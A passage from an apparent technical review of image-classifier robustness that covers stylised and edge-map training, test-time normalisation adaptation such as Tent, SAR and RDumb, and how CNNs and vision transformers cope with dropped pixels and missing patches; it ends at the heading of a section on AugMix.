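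Adding stylised images to the ordinary training images lowered mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Error fell on 13 of the 15 distortions, by about 14 points for the three kinds of noise and 15 for pixelation, and rose slightly for zoom blur and brightness. None of the 15 distortions was in the training data, so the improvement counts as transfer.

The network trained only on stylised images had a slightly worse mCE than the ordinary one, despite its shape bias of 81%. Its poor accuracy on clean photographs accounts for much of that. By the measure in the last column, distortion added the fewest errors to this network, but a network that starts with more errors has less accuracy to lose. Further training on ordinary photographs undid more than half of the improvement in mCE from mixed training.

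Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to shape, because noise and weather change an object's texture more easily than its form. But repainting photographs makes texture uninformative and also gives the network a far more varied set of images, which could also explain the improvement. Results from the original networks are a small reason not to credit shape alone, since AlexNet had almost twice the shape bias of ResNet-50 but made more errors on ImageNet-C.

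### More shape bias, less robustness

To separate the two effects, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) raised shape bias without repainting photographs. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, they used an edge-detection program to turn each training image into white contours on black, which preserve shape but contain no natural texture.

They also gave the edge maps the style of paintings, and made another version by averaging these stylised edges with the original photograph, pixel by pixel. They trained a ResNet-18 on each kind of image, using the same 20 ImageNet categories. They then trained each network further with ordinary photographs included, so that all of them reached about 87% accuracy on clean images.

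The next table shows their results on 100 cue-conflict images and on the 15 ImageNet-C distortions. The values in the shape bias column come from applying Geirhos and colleagues' formula to the counts.

| First training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy under distortion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
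| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps averaged with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training with edge maps produced more than three times the shape bias of ordinary training but slightly lower accuracy on distorted images. Of the five alternatives to the ordinary network, the most accurate on distorted images had the lowest shape bias. The four networks that were more robust than the ordinary one were all trained with stylised images.

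Mummadi and colleagues compare shape bias by counting shape answers, which puts the edge-map network ahead of the one trained on stylised photographs. The formula reverses that order because the network trained on stylised photographs gave almost no texture answers. A separate test supports their ranking. They cut images that the networks had classified correctly into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which should hurt a network more if it relies on global shape. In versions without extra measures against texture, accuracy fell to 67% for the ordinary network, 38% for the one trained on stylised photographs and 34% for the edge-map network. The comparison between edge maps and ordinary photographs doesn't depend on which measure of shape bias is used.

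The same pattern appeared in larger tests. On 200 categories, the network trained on edge maps and then stylised photographs gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs alone, but was less accurate under distortion (47.7% against 52.4%). For ResNet-50s on the original 20 categories, training on edge maps lowered accuracy from 58.0% to 52.2%, while stylised photographs raised it to 78.2%. Burgert and colleagues also cite Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison of ResNet-50s as evidence that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

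Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as strong data augmentation and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Repainting photographs in the style of other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as using the style of paintings. The proportion of photograph to stylised edges mattered, and too much of either reduced accuracy. They suggest that training images should vary a lot in appearance while still resembling photographs.

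This seems the best reading of the evidence, but edge maps are a rather narrow way to teach shape. They leave out shading, and their thin lines are fine detail, which many distortions damage. The experiments show that relying more on shape isn't enough to make a network robust, though other kinds of shape cue might still help against distortion.

In a further experiment, Mummadi and colleagues froze the filters of the network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to each filter's responses. Training these few parameters on Gaussian blur raised accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. Training them instead on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network had apparently learned filters useful for both purposes but gave them too little weight. Mummadi and colleagues intended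 the experiment only to study what the filters contain.

### When networks learn fragile cues

Early layers may also become more fragile during training. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a ResNet-18's responses to clean and distorted images throughout training. In the first layers, the responses were most similar early in training and then diverged, especially for severe distortions. In the deeper layers, the similarity fluctuated without a comparable decline.

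Yang and colleagues then tried two ways of stopping this drift in a ResNet-50. In one, they froze the first layers early and let the rest of the network continue training. In the other, they reset the first layers to their earlier weights partway through and trained them very slowly from then on. Freezing raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%, without any new kind of training image. Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise and raised accuracy from the same 39.2% to 49.4%, so the early layers probably account for only part of the problem.

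Robustness "emerges" early, according to the paper's title, but one of the paper's tests makes this doubtful. Yang and colleagues froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 after between 0 and 40 passes through the data, and robustness declined slightly the later they froze them. Freezing at 0 leaves those layers with their random starting weights. If that works at least as well as freezing later, the benefit may come from preventing harmful later learning, and the early layers may not need to learn anything robust first.

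When Yang and colleagues combined freezing or resetting with standard augmentation or regularisation, accuracy on clean images usually fell by about two percentage points. When the task was to label every pixel in street scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness, one network gained an average of 0.1 points and another gained 0.7, but both did slightly worse in rain.

The link to texture is indirect. The modified networks made fewer errors when the researchers disturbed middle and high frequencies, and they responded differently to shuffled patches, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a shift from local texture to global shape. These tests compare fully trained networks, so they can't show when a network starts to depend on texture. Repeating a cue-conflict test throughout training would address that more directly.

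## Shifted activation statistics and correction at test time

Mummadi and colleagues made a network much more accurate on blurred images by training only the scale and offset in its normalisation layers. A simpler correction replaces the mean and variance that batch normalisation stored during training, because distortion can make those values wrong. This requires no labels or further training.

### When the stored values no longer fit

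For each response x of a filter, batch normalisation computes

y = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's responses, and γ and β are the learned scale and offset. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images, while the stored values represent the whole training set.

Suppose a filter's responses to clean images have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, with γ = 1 and β = 0. In a ResNet, the next step usually replaces negative values with 0, so about half the responses get through. If a distortion halves every response, the mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation 0.5. A response of 3 on the clean image is now 1.5:

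- clean image: (3 − 2)/1 = 1
- distorted image, stored values: (1.5 − 2)/1 = −0.5, which becomes 0
- distorted image, new values: (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1

With the stored values, only responses more than two standard deviations above the new mean get through, about 2% of them if they are normally distributed. The next layer receives almost nothing from this filter, so its responses no longer match its stored values either, and the error spreads through the network.

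New values fully correct this example because the distortion changed only the scale. Noise is harder to correct. If it adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the clean responses, their variance rises from 1 to 2. Dividing by the new standard deviation restores the overall spread, but half of the variance is still noise.

### Re-estimating the mean and variance

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this correction on ImageNet-C. They argued that a camera in a sandstorm, or with dust on its lens, produces many images with the same distortion, which a network can use without labels. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed the same idea at about the same time.

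A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so Schneider and colleagues blended the old and new values:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ,

where μₛ is the stored mean, μₜ is the mean on the distorted images, and n is the number of those images. The same formula applies to the variance. N determines how much weight the stored values get. With n = 8 and N = 16, for example, they get two thirds of the weight.

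ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 when the correction used all 50,000 images with the same distortion and severity, and no stored values (N = 0). The next table shows its mCE with smaller batches.

| Distorted images per batch (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |

Even one test image helps if the stored values get most of the weight in the average. Each filter in the first layer of a ResNet-50 produces 112 × 112 = 12,544 responses to a single image, which provides many values for estimating the statistics. The last convolutional layers have only 49 responses per filter, all from the same object and background, so the statistics estimated there are much less reliable.

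### How much of the failure this repairs

ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly but only 39.2% of distorted ones, a loss of 36.9 percentage points. Re-estimating the activation statistics raises accuracy on distorted images to 50.7%, which recovers 11.5 points, or about 31% of the loss. The share recovered, calculated from Schneider and colleagues' error rates, varies between groups of distortions.

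| Distortions | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3 | 58.4 | 30 |
| Blur | 64.9 | 55.7 | 22 |
| Weather | 53.9 | 43.8 | 33 |
| Digital | 54.4 | 41.5 | 42 |

The researchers conclude that changes in mean and variance explain most of the loss, but this seems too strong because more than two thirds of the loss remains after correction. Their main evidence is that networks make more errors on distortions that shift these statistics further. But the size of the shift also predicts the errors of corrected networks, so it may partly measure how severe the distortion is. The remaining errors could come from lost information, damaged cues, or changes in how filters respond together, which the mean and variance of each filter can't capture.

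Correction at test time also adds to the benefits of better training. It raises an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on distorted images to 50.7%, about the same as that of a ResNet-50 trained on Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise (50.4%). Applying the correction to the noise-trained network raises its accuracy to 58.0%.

The statistics may also help explain why training on Gaussian noise transfers to other types of noise. Schneider and colleagues found that distortions in the same family mostly shift the statistics in similar ways, so a network trained on one type of noise may already have statistics that suit another.

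The correction may be unnecessary for networks trained on far more images. It lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7, but made almost no difference to one first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 before, 51.6 after). A larger network trained on the same Instagram images got slightly worse.

### Tent: adapting by lowering entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and continued training the network on the test images. Without labels, they needed another quantity to minimise, and chose the entropy of the predictions:

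H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c),

summed over the categories c. Entropy is high when a network is unsure. With two categories, probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0.69, while 90% and 10% give 0.33. The researchers chose it because confident predictions are more often correct, even on distorted images.

For each batch, Tent re-estimates μ and σ and makes its predictions. It then adjusts γ and β slightly to lower the entropy of those predictions, and uses the new values for the next batch. All other weights stay fixed, so Tent trains less than 1% of the network's parameters.

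On ImageNet-C, re-estimating the statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, and Tent lowered it to 44.0%. If the network's error rates before adaptation matched those of Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50, Tent recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to distortion.

A weakness of the objective is that a network can reach zero entropy by assigning every image to the same category with complete certainty. Tent also does not check whether a confident prediction is correct. It lowered the error of a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%, but when the network was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

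### Small batches, mixed distortions and long runs

These tests ran Tent under favourable conditions, with large batches of shuffled images that all had the same distortion. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed one condition at a time. They also tested networks with group normalisation or layer normalisation, which calculate the mean and variance within each image. The table shows accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C.

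| Network | No adaptation (%) | Tent, 15 distortions mixed (%) | Tent, images in category order (%) | Tent, one image per batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 13.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| ViT, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 16.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 |

With batch normalisation, all three changes make the estimated statistics misleading. The average over a mixed batch may fit none of its distortions. Schneider and colleagues had found that, in this case, even re-estimating the statistics without further training reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. In a batch of only dog images, a filter that responds to fur has a high mean, so subtracting that mean removes evidence that the images show dogs. Such batches could easily occur in practice, since a camera often films the same scene for minutes.

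Batch size still matters in newer work. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) adds new trainable layers to a network and reports that also updating the normalisation layers became effective only with larger batches.

Group and layer normalisation avoid unreliable batch statistics, but Tent can still fail with them. Niu and colleagues found that a network with group normalisation gradually assigned all images to one category under severe Gaussian noise. Just before this collapse, some images produced unusually large changes to the parameters.

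The paper's own method, SAR, ignores images with high-entropy predictions and favours parameter values where small changes would not raise the entropy much. If the average entropy falls too low, it restores the original parameters. On the ViT, SAR reached between 56% and 58% accuracy in all three conditions.

Collapse can also take a long time to appear. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built CCC, a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run. The older test, which presents the 15 ImageNet-C distortions one after another, has 750,000. Each CCC image has two distortions, and across successive images one gradually fades while the other grows stronger, as when fog turns to rain. The researchers chose the combinations to keep an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy nearly constant, so that a fall in accuracy over time comes from the adaptation.

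| Method, on a ResNet-50 | Older test (%) | CCC, medium difficulty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Re-estimated statistics only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions. It did very well on the older test but collapsed on the longer one. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. This prevented collapse here but not on a ViT, where accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. Re-estimating the statistics without training never led to collapse, so the entropy training must be the cause.

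RDumb runs ETA and resets the network to its original state every 1,000 batches. ETA adapts to a new distortion within about 200 batches, so each reset reduces average accuracy only slightly. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy still drops sharply after each reset, and that the best interval is unlikely to be the same in every setting. Such a drop could matter a great deal in a car, even if average accuracy is good.

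### Why transformers are different

A ViT normally uses layer normalisation, which has the same form as batch normalisation but computes μ and σ from the numbers that describe one patch of one image. Layer normalisation therefore stores no mean or variance from training that could become outdated.

Suppose the numbers (2, 4, 6) describe a patch. Layer normalisation turns them into (−1.22, 0, 1.22), before any learned scale and offset. If a distortion halves all three numbers, the result is the same. But if it adds 4 to the first number only, all three outputs change, giving (0.71, −1.41, 0.71). Batch normalisation with statistics recomputed on the distorted images would remove this constant addition, because it normalises each feature separately.

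Transformers can still pass unfamiliar values to later layers, but re-estimating a stored mean won't correct those values. The unadapted ViT in Niu and colleagues' test classified only 29.9% of severely distorted images correctly, so outdated statistics can't be the only cause of failure. Replacing batch normalisation doesn't solve the problem for CNNs either. Schneider and colleagues measured a mean corruption error (mCE) of 72.4 for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which is better than an ordinary ResNet-50 but 10 points worse than one with corrected statistics.

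Researchers can still adapt the learned scale and offset of layer normalisation, as Tent and SAR do. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR and tests the extended method on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions, with one image per batch. The method raised a ViT's accuracy from 43.1% to 62.8%, while Tent lowered it to 40.5%. *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) instead adjusts the attention layers and reports 66.5% on ImageNet-R, 4.5 points above SAR in its own comparison. These results show that transformers can adapt to a change of style, which is a different problem from noise or fog.

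Vision-language models such as CLIP turn an image and a description of each category into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and choose the category whose embedding is most similar to the image's. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that distortion moves image embeddings away from the text embeddings. The initial predictions are then often wrong, and a method like Tent can reinforce the mistakes.

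SubTTA adjusts the image network's normalisation layers so that the main directions in which image embeddings vary line up with those of the text embeddings. It then discards the part of each image embedding that lies outside the text directions, since this part is more likely to describe things like background colour. On ImageNet-C, a model with a ViT scored 24.5% without adaptation, 25.2% with Tent and 32.2% with SubTTA, so it still misclassified about two thirds of the images with SubTTA. Under Gaussian noise, Tent cut its accuracy from 11.1% to 5.2%, while SubTTA raised it to 21.2%.

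Normalisation layers seem to be a good place to adapt these models. *Mint* (2025) adapted different parts of a vision-language model's image network and compared the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adapting all the layer normalisation layers gave 71.0%, compared with 63.4% for the last block and 63.6% for the layer that first processes the patches.

### Divisive normalisation in fog and darkness

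Another approach builds the correction into the network before training. Divisive normalisation, modelled on neurons in the visual system, divides each response by the activity around it. A simple version is

yᵢ = xᵢ / (b + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · |xⱼ|),

where the sum runs over neighbouring responses, the weights wᵢⱼ determine how much each one counts, and b is a constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a response is 4, the weighted sum is 10 and b = 1. The output is 4/11 ≈ 0.36. If fog halves all the responses, the output is 2/6 ≈ 0.33, so it falls by only 8%.

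Because this calculation is local, it can correct distant, foggy parts of a scene more strongly than nearby ones, whereas batch normalisation applies the same μ and σ at every position. *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation* (2022) gives this as a reason for adding such layers to networks that segment street scenes, labelling every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

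*Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) added divisive normalisation to a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, and tested it under changes in brightness, contrast and the colour of the light. The addition improved results in every condition tested, with larger gains in darkness and heavy fog. In one example, the ordinary U-Net stopped detecting a car at a medium level of fog, while the modified network's output changed little.

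Hernández Cámara (2026) argues in *Self-driving cars struggle to see at night or in fog* that imitating the brain in this way can make self-driving cars safe. The segmentation results support the narrower claim that local normalisation helps when light or contrast changes. It may work less well on noise, because dividing a faint, grainy region by its low activity amplifies the grain along with the object.

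## Dropped pixels and missing patches: convolutional networks and transformers compared

Normalisation works best when a distortion changes a whole region in a similar way, as fog does. Dropped pixels are harder to correct because each one puts a large error at a single point.

### What a black pixel does to a filter

Suppose a camera points at a plain grey wall of brightness v = 0.5, and each pixel turns black with probability p = 0.2. The pixels then have:

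- mean = (1 − p) · v = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- variance = p · (1 − p) · v² = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04, standard deviation = 0.2

Dropping pixels both darkens the image and adds noise. The noise grows in proportion to brightness, so its standard deviation would be 0.4 on a white wall but 0.04 on a dark wall of brightness 0.1.

Black sounds like the absence of a signal, but a network doesn't receive it that way. Before an image enters the network, software usually subtracts the average ImageNet value of each colour channel and divides by that channel's standard deviation. For red, these are 0.485 and 0.229:

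- grey wall: (0.5 − 0.485)/0.229 ≈ 0.07
- dropped pixel: (0 − 0.485)/0.229 ≈ −2.12

The wall ends up close to zero, while the dropped pixel becomes a large negative number.

A 3 × 3 filter that detects vertical edges in the red channel can have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. On the intact wall, the two outer columns cancel, so the response is 0. If one pixel in the left column turns black, its contribution changes from −0.07 to +2.12, and the response rises to about 2.2. A real edge, where brightness rises from 0.5 to 0.6, produces a response of only 3 × 0.1/0.229 ≈ 1.3. With 20% of pixels dropped, the response to the blank wall has a standard deviation of about 2.1, and the average response to the real edge falls to about 1.0.

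Each first-layer filter in ResNet-50 covers 49 pixels, of which about ten would be black. The chance that all 49 are intact is about 2 in 100,000, so almost every first-layer response is affected. A network can learn to cope with this, as Geirhos and colleagues' networks did when trained on salt-and-pepper noise, but clean photographs contain no examples of it.

### Google's image service in 2017

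In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested a commercial system that returned labels for any image. They used its public website and knew nothing about the model behind it. They added impulse noise, which sets about half of the damaged colour values to 0 and the rest to 255.

For each image, they started with 5% noise and added 5 points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, the labels changed at 14.25% noise on average, and every photograph's labels had changed by 35%. A teapot became "Biology" at 10%, and an airplane became "Bird" at 20%. Face detection needed more noise to fail, 23.8% on average over 40 portraits. These percentages are shares of colour values, and each pixel has three, so 14.25% noise damages about 37% of the pixels if the channels fail independently.

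Hosseini and colleagues then filtered out the noise before submitting the images, and the service returned mostly the original labels. It had labeled the original photograph of a gazelle "Gazelle" with 91% confidence. With 10% noise, that label disappeared and "Ecosystem" came first. Filtering brought "Gazelle" back at 91%, so the noisy image evidently still contained the information needed to identify it. But the researchers chose each filter to suit the noise they had added, which would be harder for a real service. When Hendrycks and Dietterich denoised every image regardless of its distortion, their average results got worse.

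The test stopped at each image's first failure, so it didn't measure the service's accuracy at any one noise level. It also covered only one version of the service. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that the service had since become more robust, although rotating an image could still change its labels.

### Dead pixels in a car's camera

Hosseini and colleagues worried that a driverless car might misidentify objects in rain, but they did not test cars or rain. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, listed how each part of a car's camera could fail. They simulated 130 variants of these failures on KITTI, a collection of street photographs taken from a moving vehicle, and ran six object detectors on the results. They scored the detectors by average precision, which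 is higher when a detector finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms.

Dead pixels did little harm. The worst case, 500 black pixels scattered over the image, lowered one detector's score from 88% to 84%. With raindrops on the lens, the same detector scored between 21% and 87%, depending on the drops. With moderate blur, no detector scored above 60%.

Dead pixels probably did so much less damage here than noise did to Google's service because they affected a smaller share of the image. Five hundred pixels are less than 1% of a KITTI image. A few dead pixels are also easier to deal with in advance, since the camera's electronics can detect and correct them.

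Ceccarelli and Secci also tested failures in a driving simulator, with 150 runs for each. The driving program had 4 collisions when given clean images and 5 when the images had a single dead pixel. The results for 200 dead pixels are less clear, because Ceccarelli and Secci describe the program as robust to them but also cite its collisions under this failure as evidence that small visual changes affect driving. The program had trained on images with dropped pixels, blur and noise, so programs without that training may not be as tolerant. Even with a completely black image, the program finished some runs on straight roads by driving ahead.

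### Blacking out whole patches

Lost data packets or an object in front of the camera can remove a whole region of an image. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) simulated this by dividing each ImageNet validation image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and blacking out a random selection. They compared ResNet-50 with several vision transformers, including the DeiT family, which was trained on ImageNet alone.

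DeiT-S, which is about the size of ResNet-50, still classified 70% of images correctly when half the patches were black. ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. The larger DeiT-B scored 37% even with 90% of the image missing.

Lost information alone can't explain ResNet-50's failure, because the transformers had the same pixels. In a clearer test, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 × 224 image. Black covered two thirds of the input, but the whole scene was still visible. DeiT-S scored 62.9% and ResNet-50 scored 5.4%. The smaller objects may explain some of that gap, but the black surroundings probably caused much of it.

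The researchers attribute the transformers' advantage to attention, which in the later layers concentrated on the remaining patches. They also compared each network's final internal description of an image before and after blacking out half the patches. The two descriptions had a correlation of 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

But the networks had also been trained differently. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) note in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the original DeiT training recipe includes erasing, which overwrites part of a training image. DeiT had therefore been trained on images with missing regions. *MixPro* (2023) reports that another training method, which mixes patches from different images, made DeiT-S more accurate at every level of missing patches. The architecture was the same, so the improvement came from training.

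In a related experiment by Bai and colleagues, one change in training removed a transformer's advantage over a CNN. They covered up to a tenth of each image with texture patches chosen to cause errors. The CNN, ResNet-50, scored 19.7%, and the transformer, DeiT-S, scored 47.7%. They then trained ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image over another, and its score rose to 49.1%. Because these patches were an attack, the result may not hold for black patches.

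### Why a transformer can leave a patch out

Researchers often remove part of an image to find out whether a network relies on it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this test can give badly misleading results with CNNs, because the network responds to the hole itself as well as to the loss of what was there.

A convolutional filter has a fixed weight for every position in its window, so there has to be a number at each position. Attention doesn't need one. For patch i, an attention layer computes

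output = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

where vⱼ is the information from patch j and sᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant it is to patch i. Both sums can run over any number of patches. Suppose three patches have equal scores and values of 2, 4 and −9, and the third is black. The output is their average, −1. If the software removes the third patch, the other two each get a weight of one half, and the output is 3. Each patch carries its own position code, so the network still receives the locations of those that remain.

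Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S of similar size on ImageNet, with random cropping and flipping as the only data augmentation. They blacked out patches for the ResNet and removed them for the transformer. With half the patches gone, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few categories that resemble the pattern of black squares, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's predictions stayed spread over the categories.

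The order in which the researchers removed patches made surprisingly little difference. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant parts first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions had little to do with the object. When the transformer's prediction changed, the new category was usually related to the old one.

Jain and colleagues also tried filling the holes with random colours and with the average ImageNet colour, which becomes zero after the usual input scaling, but neither was much better than black. Even zero isn't neutral, because it forms an edge wherever it meets a brighter or darker region. Filling the holes with a blurred copy of the image worked somewhat better, but it also restores some of the missing information.

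The researchers blacked out patches for the ResNet but removed them for the transformer, which may seem unfair, so they also tested the transformer with black patches. It did worse than with the patches removed, but still much better than the ResNet. Since both networks had the same data augmentation, this is better evidence for an effect of architecture than the comparison with DeiT.

However, training can remove much of the CNN's weakness. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half the patches of each image blacked out, its predictions changed far less often. The same training made little difference to the transformer.

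### From missing patches to missing pixels

A classifier that tolerates missing patches may tolerate scattered missing pixels less well. When Naseer and colleagues tested both, the transformers were still more accurate than ResNet-50 with scattered pixels missing, but when half the image was removed, accuracy was generally lower with missing pixels than with missing patches.

The likely reason is that removing half the patches leaves 98 of them intact, whereas dropping pixels damages nearly all of them. A patch contains 256 pixels, so with only 20% of pixels missing, the chance that a patch has lost none is 0.8²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻²⁵. The matrix that a ViT applies to each patch computes weighted sums of its pixels, as a convolutional filter does. The large negative values from black pixels therefore enter every patch's description before attention can reduce their effect.

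Removing the damaged patches wouldn't help. Jain and colleagues remove a patch if any part of it is missing, so 200 dead pixels scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image would remove about 125 of its 196 patches, although only 0.4% of the pixels are dead. The locations of the missing pixels must also be known.

With larger holes too, the transformers did best when the holes lined up with the borders of their patches or of blocks of patches. When Naseer and colleagues shifted the holes off this grid, the transformers generally kept their lead, but one of them, ViT-L, became much less accurate. With very large holes, the difference between the transformers and ResNet-50 narrowed considerably, probably because the object was often gone.

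For a simple repair program, the order of difficulty is reversed. It can estimate a single missing pixel from its neighbours, as the filter in the Google experiment did, but a pixel in the middle of a missing patch has no intact neighbours to copy from.

### Architecture and training recipe

Early comparisons on other distortions favoured transformers, but Bai and colleagues point out that these often compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a transformer with 86 million. The training data and methods also differed. Bai and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet alone, for 100 passes through the data, and changed the ResNet's training recipe step by step.

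| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.4 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50, that schedule and DeiT's optimiser | 76.4 | 59.3 |
| ResNet-50, full DeiT recipe | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 |

The paper calls these scores mCE, but ResNet-50's score of 57.9 is much closer to its plain average error (about 61%) than to its usual mCE of 76.7. The scores can therefore be compared with one another but not with the mCE values in earlier tables.

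The best recipe for ResNet-50 combined the smoother schedule with two kinds of augmentation, RandAug (random image transformations) and Mixup (blending pairs of images). It closed 5.6 points of the 9.9-point gap between the two networks on ImageNet-C. Bai and colleagues conclude that the recipe is not the key to the difference. That seems too strong for ImageNet-C, where the recipe accounts for more than half the gap. The conclusion fits better on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, where the best recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3.2% to 6.3%, while DeiT-S reached 12.2%.

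They also tried distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S scored 54.2 on ImageNet-C (lower is better), much worse than its teacher. A DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 scored 49.3, much better than its teacher's 55.6. Each student stayed closer to the usual score for its own architecture than to its teacher's score, which supports the idea that architecture affects robustness.

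The remaining advantage was smaller when the CNN was larger. With 300 passes through the data, DeiT-S scored 42.8 and a ResNet-101 with twice as many parameters scored 45.8, at nearly equal clean accuracy. Using a transformer also doesn't guarantee better robustness. In Naseer and colleagues' results, which use the standard mCE, the small DeiT-T scored 71.1, worse than the 65.3 of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix.

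### Which part of the architecture matters

CNNs and transformers differ in more than attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), two members of Bai's team and their co-authors borrowed parts of the transformer design without the attention. They cut the input into patches, used larger filters, and reduced the number of activation and normalisation layers. They report that the resulting CNNs were at least as robust as transformers. This undercuts the earlier conclusion that attention-like design was the key, but still suggests that architecture is important.

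Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, reached a similar result with existing networks. They found that recent CNNs, particularly ConvNeXt, could match or beat the best transformers of the time, but neither type was clearly better overall. Both also relied too much on textures and backgrounds. This is consistent with later tests by Burgert and colleagues, in which a ConvNeXtV2 and a ViT lost almost the same share of their accuracy when texture was reduced.

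Which model appears more robust can also depend on the test. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) criticises earlier benchmarks for comparing models at a single perturbation strength, and introduces a broader benchmark called ARES-Bench. In Bai and colleagues' tests with adversarial perturbations, for example, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8% under a very small perturbation, but both scored zero under a larger one.

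A third factor, training data, can't explain DeiT-S's lead in Bai and colleagues' tests, because both networks were trained only on ImageNet. It still complicates comparisons that involve transformers trained on web-scale collections.

Architecture may matter most near the input, where better training seems to help least. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of different layers of a ResNet-50 to see where distortion reduced accuracy. AugMix, Mixup and a modern training recipe all greatly reduced this loss in the deeper layers, but the first and tenth layers were almost as fragile as before. Yang and colleagues did not test dropped pixels separately, but if the same pattern holds for them, training mostly teaches later layers to compensate for the false edges that the first filters produce.

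## Training on mixed image transformations: AugMix and ImageNet-C-bar

AugMix was one of the training methods that made the deeper layers of a ResNet-50 more robust in Yang and colleagues' comparison. It alters training photographs with simple operations such as rotation, but not with any of the 15 distortions in ImageNet-C, yet it lowers the error on all 15. Whether it would also help with distortions outside the benchmark depends on why it works.

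### How AugMix alters a photograph

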